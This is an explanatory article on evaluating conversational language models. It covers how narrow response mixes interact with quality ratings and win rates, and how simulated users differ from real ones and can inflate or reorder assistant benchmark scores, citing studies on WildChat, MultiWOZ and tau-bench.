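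The friend and the therapist may also have received equal helpfulness ratings because they often behaved alike. The friend agreed with the user's explanation of events only 13 percentage points more often than the therapist did. Chi and colleagues acknowledge that agreement is sometimes appropriate, for example when someone has treated the user unfairly, and they didn't measure whether it harmed anyone.

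### Good responses from a narrow mix

A model can get high ratings for every response and still produce a narrow mix. Suppose people rate informs about the retreat at 4.2 out of 5, questions and commissives at 4.1, and directives at 4.0. A model that always informs averages 4.2, while one with the human mix averages 4.13. In a real example, people preferred the uniform, templated support messages to those of paid writers.

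A model whose responses vary less than people's may make a better assistant. If 60 percent of users want information and 40 percent want to be asked a question, an assistant that always gives information satisfies 60 percent of them. An assistant that chooses between the two replies at random, in those same proportions, satisfies only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52 percent on average. Variety helps only if the assistant can tell which users want which reply, or if it offers them a choice.

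This argument holds for a single reply to a user the assistant knows nothing about. It is weaker when the same person receives the same kind of reply many times, or when people want ideas that differ from everyone else's. It doesn't apply when a model stands in for people, because the results would leave out the 40 percent who would have wanted a question.

A win rate, the share of comparisons in which a model's response is preferred, can hide such groups. A win rate of 60 percent could mean that everyone prefers the model's responses on 60 percent of requests, or that 60 percent of people always prefer them and the rest never do. In the second case, switching to that model would make every response worse for 40 percent of people.

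Close results are also unstable. If 52 percent of people prefer one response, a panel of 25 will favour the other about 42 percent of the time. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) recommends reporting the distribution of preferences instead of a single win rate when raters barely agree. It found that language-model judges were strongly biased towards creative writing from reasoning models, so replacing people with judges may make results more stable but no more accurate.

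### Which benchmark conclusions hold?

| Conclusion | Do high ratings or win rates support it? | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's responses are good | Yes, for similar requests and raters | The ratings themselves |
| Its responses resemble people's | No | Human and model mixes for the same contexts |
| It can produce a range of responses | No | Many samples per context |
| It can stand in for people | No | A match with people in each context and over whole conversations |

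The MT-Bench gain from making MBR decoding sensitive to structure belongs in the first row. If the gain holds up with better judges, it shows that the method chose better responses, but not that OLMo 2's mix of responses was closer to people's.

Text that resembles human writing is often also of higher quality. *Reference-Based Analysis of Coherence and Diversity in Open-Ended Text Generation* (Garcés Arias, 2026) found that people tended to give higher ratings to text whose coherence and diversity were more typical of human writing. The strength of this relationship varied with the set-up, so neither similarity to human writing nor quality is a safe substitute for the other.

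Schaeffer and colleagues argue that homogeneity is a comparative property. A report that calls a model more uniform than people should therefore include:

- who wrote the human responses, what instructions they had, and how the researchers checked that they didn't use a language model
- the model version, the full prompt, the temperature and any rule that drops unlikely tokens
- the number of human and model responses per context
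- how the researchers sorted responses into kinds, with the labeller's accuracy on human and model text separately
- the share of each kind and the distance between the two mixes in each context, as well as the pooled figures
- the same distance between two groups of people
- quality ratings as a separate result, with their spread across raters

Few existing datasets have enough human replies for all of this, but developers can still use the score that compares two model replies with one human reply. DailyDialog already contains human replies labeled with their dialogue acts, so developers would only need to sample two model replies per context and label them.

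## How does a narrow mix of user behaviour affect tests with simulated users?

Testing a conversational assistant requires someone to talk to it. Human testers are slow and expensive, so developers often use a user simulator instead. The simulator gets a goal, such as returning an air purifier, writes the user's messages and sends a stop signal once the goal is met. Several studies show that simulated users behave differently from real ones, and that assistants often have higher success rates with them. There is much less evidence on whether these differences change which of two assistants scores higher.

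### The mix of users is part of the score

Suppose users fall into several kinds, k. If each kind makes up a share w(k) of the test conversations, and an assistant succeeds with that kind at a rate a(k), then

Score = Σ w(k) a(k), summed over all kinds of user

The success rates are properties of the assistant, but the shares come from the test. When a simulator plays the users, its own structure mix sets the shares, usually without anyone having chosen them. Here is an invented example with two kinds of user and two assistants:

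| Kind of user | Share, real | Share, simulated | A succeeds | B succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States everything at once | 40% | 90% | 90% | 80% |
| Gives details only when asked | 60% | 10% | 50% | 70% |

With real users, A scores 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 66 percent and B scores 74 percent. With simulated users, A scores 86 percent and B scores 79 percent. The simulator overstates both scores, but it overstates A's by more, so it wrongly ranks A above B. A scores higher than B only when more than two-thirds of users state everything at once.

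A's lead over B is Σ w(k) [a(k) − b(k)]. Replacing the real shares with simulated ones can change this lead by at most the total variation distance between the two mixes, times the difference between A's largest and smallest lead across the kinds of user. In the example, that is 0.50 × (10 + 20) = 15 points, enough to turn a deficit of 8 points into a lead of 7. If B were better with both kinds of user, no mix could put A ahead. A wrong mix is therefore most likely to reverse the ranking when two assistants have similar overall scores but do well with different kinds of user.

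All this assumes that an assistant does equally well with real and simulated users of the same kind. But a simulated user who waits to be asked may answer more clearly than a real one, and correcting the share of each kind of user wouldn't fix that.

### Predicting a user's next message

Early work tested whether a simulator could reproduce a particular user's next message. *Real or Robotic?* (Ivey, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) took the first user message and the chatbot's answer from 2,000 English conversations in WildChat. Nine models then wrote the user's second message, using 46 different prompts. The researchers correlated the simulated messages with the real ones on 21 measures, such as length, politeness and topic.

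The correlations were low, but 12 people who tried the same task did little better. They matched the real users more closely than the models did in syntax, but not in vocabulary, meaning or style. Low similarity to one user's message is weak evidence against a simulator, because another person would often have written something different too.

The clearest difference was in when users ended the conversation. The models continued 87 to 99 percent of the time and were worse than chance at predicting which conversations had ended, while the human annotators were better than chance. This could matter for testing because a user who leaves after a poor first answer gives the assistant no opportunity to correct it, and such users were rare in these simulations.

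### Twenty-four simulators compared with real users

Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, compared whole populations of users instead of matching individual messages. They used 5,000 WildChat conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing, and proceeded in four steps:

1. GPT-4o's summary of what the user wanted in each conversation became the simulator's goal.
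2. Each of 24 simulators pursued these goals in new conversations with a fixed assistant, Qwen3.5 122B.
3. The same Qwen model described the user's behaviour in every real and simulated conversation.
4. Software turned the descriptions into embeddings, sorted them into 500 clusters and compared the share of real and simulated users in each cluster.

The descriptions covered six facets. Four concerned the whole conversation: how users made requests, responded to the assistant, gave background information and expressed themselves. The other two labelled each message with dialogue acts. One used DAMSL, a scheme that covers a message's effect on later turns and its relation to earlier ones. The other used 12 labels adapted from the Schema-Guided Dialogue (SGD) dataset, such as inform, request and thank.

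As a human control, the researchers matched each real conversation with one in which a different user had a similar goal. The table shows Jensen–Shannon divergences from the original users, and the highest possible value is about 0.69. UserLM-8b is a small model trained to write user messages.

| Behaviour compared | Other real users | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | UserLM-8b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All facets, writing | 0.020 | 0.479 | 0.466 | 0.411 |
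| All facets, coding | 0.028 | 0.248 | 0.246 | 0.349 |
| Requests, coding | 0.039 | 0.163 | 0.126 | 0.229 |
| Responses, coding | 0.032 | 0.302 | 0.279 | 0.408 |
| Background information, coding | 0.029 | 0.222 | 0.202 | 0.242 |
| Style, coding | 0.028 | 0.417 | 0.550 | 0.356 |
| DAMSL acts, coding | 0.026 | 0.429 | 0.425 | 0.431 |
| SGD acts, coding | 0.321 | 0.627 | 0.676 | 0.505 |

Two random samples of this size from the same population would differ by about 0.025, so the two groups of real users were nearly indistinguishable overall. Even the best simulators differed greatly from real users, and the weakest differed by 0.61 on coding and 0.66 on writing. UserLM-8b did best on writing, but its training data came from WildChat and overlapped with the test data.

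Dialogue acts were among the weakest facets. The SGD result is hard to interpret because even the two groups of real users differed by 0.32. Forward KL tends to exceed backward KL for SGD acts in coding, which Mehri and colleagues take to mean that simulators miss some of the variety in people's acts. But the real users show the same imbalance, at 0.63 against 0.41, so the imbalance may come from the method. The DAMSL result is more convincing because its control is close to zero.

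The terms that distinguished the clusters suggest how Gemini 3.1 Pro's simulated coding users differed from real ones. The model reproduced users who asked for alternatives or pointed out errors, but it missed terse users who issued commands and treated the assistant as a tool, and it produced too many friendly, grateful users.

Two features of the set-up may have widened the gap between real and simulated users. The real users had mostly talked to GPT-3.5, while the simulated ones talked to a much newer assistant. People have less to correct when an assistant makes fewer mistakes, and the human control can't show this effect because both of its groups came from WildChat. The simulators also had to send a stop signal, which real users don't do. Several terms typical of simulated users mention termination, so the signal may have been counted as user behaviour.

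The simulators were often more like one another than like people. The divergence between two simulators was below 0.10 in 30 percent of comparisons. An assistant's wins with several simulators are therefore not independent evidence that it would win with people.

Mixing simulators helped a little. When Mehri and colleagues chose at random between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 for each conversation, the divergence fell to 0.226 on coding and 0.459 on writing. Some benefit from mixing is built into the measure, because an even mixture can't be further from people than the average of its two simulators. For the mixture to beat the better simulator, the two have to make different mistakes. Adding Claude Haiku 4.5 to Gemma 4 31B, which it resembled, raised the divergence on coding from 0.297 to 0.346.

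In a preliminary test on writing, the base version of Qwen3.5 4B had a divergence from human responses of 0.557, compared with 0.609 for the post-trained version. This fits the evidence that post-training narrows a model's responses, but the test covered only one pair of models on one task, and the base model's responses were still very far from people's.

### Does the right act come at the right time?

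*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* compares base and post-trained models on a larger scale, using 807 points in MultiWOZ conversations where the user was about to speak. Each model wrote eight possible messages at each point, and a classifier labelled their acts. The paper compares people's and models' shares of single acts and of sequences of two or three acts. Because the model replaced only the user's message, the sequences test whether its act fits the turns around it.

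The table shows the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, so its values can't be compared directly with those in the previous table.

| Model | Single acts, base | Single acts, post-trained | Three acts, base | Three acts, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.198 | 0.265 | 0.346 | 0.407 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.181 | 0.195 | 0.330 | 0.346 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.168 | 0.107 | 0.325 | 0.310 |
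| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.175 | 0.119 | 0.325 | 0.321 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.190 | 0.138 | 0.338 | 0.343 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.180 | 0.184 | 0.331 | 0.389 |

The paper concludes that base models better reflect how people behave in conversation, but its results are mixed. For single acts, the post-trained model was closer to people in three of the six pairs. For sequences of three acts, the base model was closer in four of the six, though the difference was tiny for Qwen3 8B. Post-training brought Qwen3 8B's overall mix of acts closer to people's without making the acts fit their context any better, which shows why the order of acts matters.

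Some of the distance comes from labelling errors, because the classifier labelled the models' acts, while the labels for the human acts came from MultiWOZ's annotations. The classifier exactly matched those annotations on 88.6 percent of the human messages.

The closest match to the human mix of acts came from a "tandem" in which the Mistral base model wrote several candidate messages and Qwen3 14B picked one. Its distance from the human mix was 0.088 for single acts and 0.280 for sequences of three acts. But the selection also made the messages less varied. The Vendi score, which measures the effective number of distinct messages, fell from 5.1 for the base model alone to 3.9, about the same as for Mistral's post-trained version.

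In a separate set of trip-planning conversations, post-trained models expressed 2.8 to 6.6 of the user's preferences per message, compared with 0.9 for people and 0.9 to 1.2 for base models. When an assistant opened by asking how the user was, the person replied with a greeting, while a post-trained model immediately asked for outdoor seating and Covid precautions. According to the paper, the counts are somewhat inflated because these models copied the wording of their instructions, which made the preferences easier to detect.

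### How far do simulated tests overstate success?

An assistant's job is easier when the user states everything at once. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, using τ-bench, a benchmark of customer service for an airline and a shop. The assistant looks up and changes records in a database, and succeeds if the database ends up in the expected state. The researchers recruited 451 people to play the customer and collected three conversations for each of 165 tasks. They then ran the same tasks with 31 user simulators, keeping GPT-5.2 as the assistant.

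They found four differences in behaviour:

- **Style.** Simulators wrote longer and more polite messages. Only 1 percent of GPT-4o's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29 percent of people's, and 49 percent contained a polite phrase, compared with 15 percent.
- **Information.** Simulators gave more details early. In one task, the person typed a name and a postcode and needed eight turns. GPT-4o wrote full sentences and finished in three.
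- **Clarification.** Some simulators hedged too much and others too little. GPT-4o expressed uncertainty in 14.6 percent of its messages, twice the human rate.
- **Reactions to problems.** Simulators complained less and more often suggested another approach, which GPT-4o did in 19.1 percent of messages and people in 8.4 percent.

Zhou and colleagues identified these behaviours by matching words and phrases, and counted reactions in all messages rather than only after the assistant had made a mistake. Because they compared average rates, their results show that the typical simulated customer differed from the typical person, but give less evidence about whether simulated customers were too much alike.

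A poor simulator can make an assistant look better or worse than it does with people. GPT-5.2 succeeded 63.6 percent of the time with people and up to 77.8 percent with simulators. Success rates were higher with most general-purpose simulators than with people, but lower with the four models trained to simulate users or write like people. The researchers attribute the lower rates to those models' difficulty in following complex instructions.

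Easier users may not explain the whole gap. People judged the assistant to have succeeded in 70.6 percent of the conversations that the database check counted as failures. If a person accepted a different flight from the one in the script, they might leave satisfied even though the conversation failed the check, while a conversation with a simulator that followed the script closely would pass. The benchmark also has known errors in its tasks and scoring, but these affect people and simulators alike.

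Simulators also gave the assistant better ratings than people did. People completed a survey after each conversation, and Zhou and colleagues compared their answers with GPT-5.1's. GPT-5.1 rated the assistant's overall performance about 0.7 points higher on a five-point scale, or 18 percent of the scale's range. It overrated how human the assistant seemed by 55 percent of the range, but gave slightly lower ratings than people did for whether the task had been completed.

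### Behaviour and success rates can disagree

A simulator that behaves more like people doesn't necessarily give a more accurate estimate of the assistant's success rate. Zhou and colleagues scored each simulator from 0 to 100 on how closely its rates of behaviour matched people's in each of the four areas. They also sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty and averaged the gap between the assistant's success rates with people and with the simulator. The table shows some contrasting cases, using the average of each simulator's four behaviour scores.

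| User | Match in behaviour | Average gap in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Another group of people | 92 | 8 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 73 | 12 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 72 | 17 points |
| GPT-4o | 66 | 10 points |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 58 | 34 points |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 49 | 8 points |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet behaved less like people than any other simulator in the table, yet its gap was no larger than the one between two groups of people. Either its unusual habits did not affect how well GPT-5.2 did, or some made the tasks easier and others made them harder. Both are possible under the score formula, because simulating the wrong share of one kind of user changes the score only if the assistant's success rate differs between kinds of user, and two errors that cancel out for one assistant might not for another.

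Telling a simulator to act more like a person can also make some of its behaviour less realistic. On 50 tasks, the researchers instructed GPT-5 mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt and show frustration. Polite messages fell from 44 to 28 percent, closer to the 11 percent for people on the same tasks. But uncertain messages rose from 7 to 13 percent, further from people's 6 percent, and the gap in success rates grew from 18 to 29 points. All the simulated customers received the same instructions. Varying the instructions across customers, in proportion to how common each behaviour is among people, might work better, but the study did not test this.

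The best simulator also depends on the setting. Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the closest to people in the WildChat comparison but came 27th of 31 in overall similarity on τ-bench. HumanLM-opinion, a model trained to simulate users, nearly tied with it on WildChat coding but came last on τ-bench. So a model that matches people well in open-ended chat may not match them in a role with a detailed script.

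### Does the better assistant still win?

Neither of the two large comparisons answers this question. Mehri and colleagues did not measure how the gap in behaviour affects the evaluation of assistants, and Zhou and colleagues had people talk to only one assistant. The ranking of five simulators stayed largely the same with a second assistant, Gemini 3.1 Pro, but that result is not evidence about the ranking of assistants.

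SimulatorArena, a benchmark by Dou and colleagues (2025), comes closer because it covers 18 assistants, in maths and writing. According to Zhou and colleagues, its simulators' evaluations correlate better with people's when the simulator receives a profile of the user. This suggests that the simulated users' behaviour affects comparisons between assistants, but a change in correlation doesn't show how often the wrong assistant wins.

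The 14-point overstatement also doesn't show whether simulated users change how assistants rank. If a simulator raised every assistant's score by 14 points, their order would stay the same. The order could reverse only if the simulator helped some assistants more than others, as in the invented example. This is plausible, because some assistants may be better at drawing out missing details, and simulators that give those details unprompted hide the difference.

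Developers can check for this risk without new human conversations if they know roughly how common each kind of user is. They can label each simulated conversation by kind of user, calculate each assistant's success rate with each kind, and weight those rates by each kind's share of real users. In the invented example, this recovers the correct scores of 66 and 74 percent. The method can't account for kinds of user that the simulator never produces, and it assumes that simulated users of each kind are as difficult as real ones.

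Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users to compare assistants broadly, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks to see whether the ranking holds. The smaller set still has to be fairly large. If the true success rates were 66 and 74 percent, and each assistant had 40 independent conversations with people, the worse assistant would score higher about 22 percent of the time. With 165 conversations each, that would still happen about 6 percent of the time.
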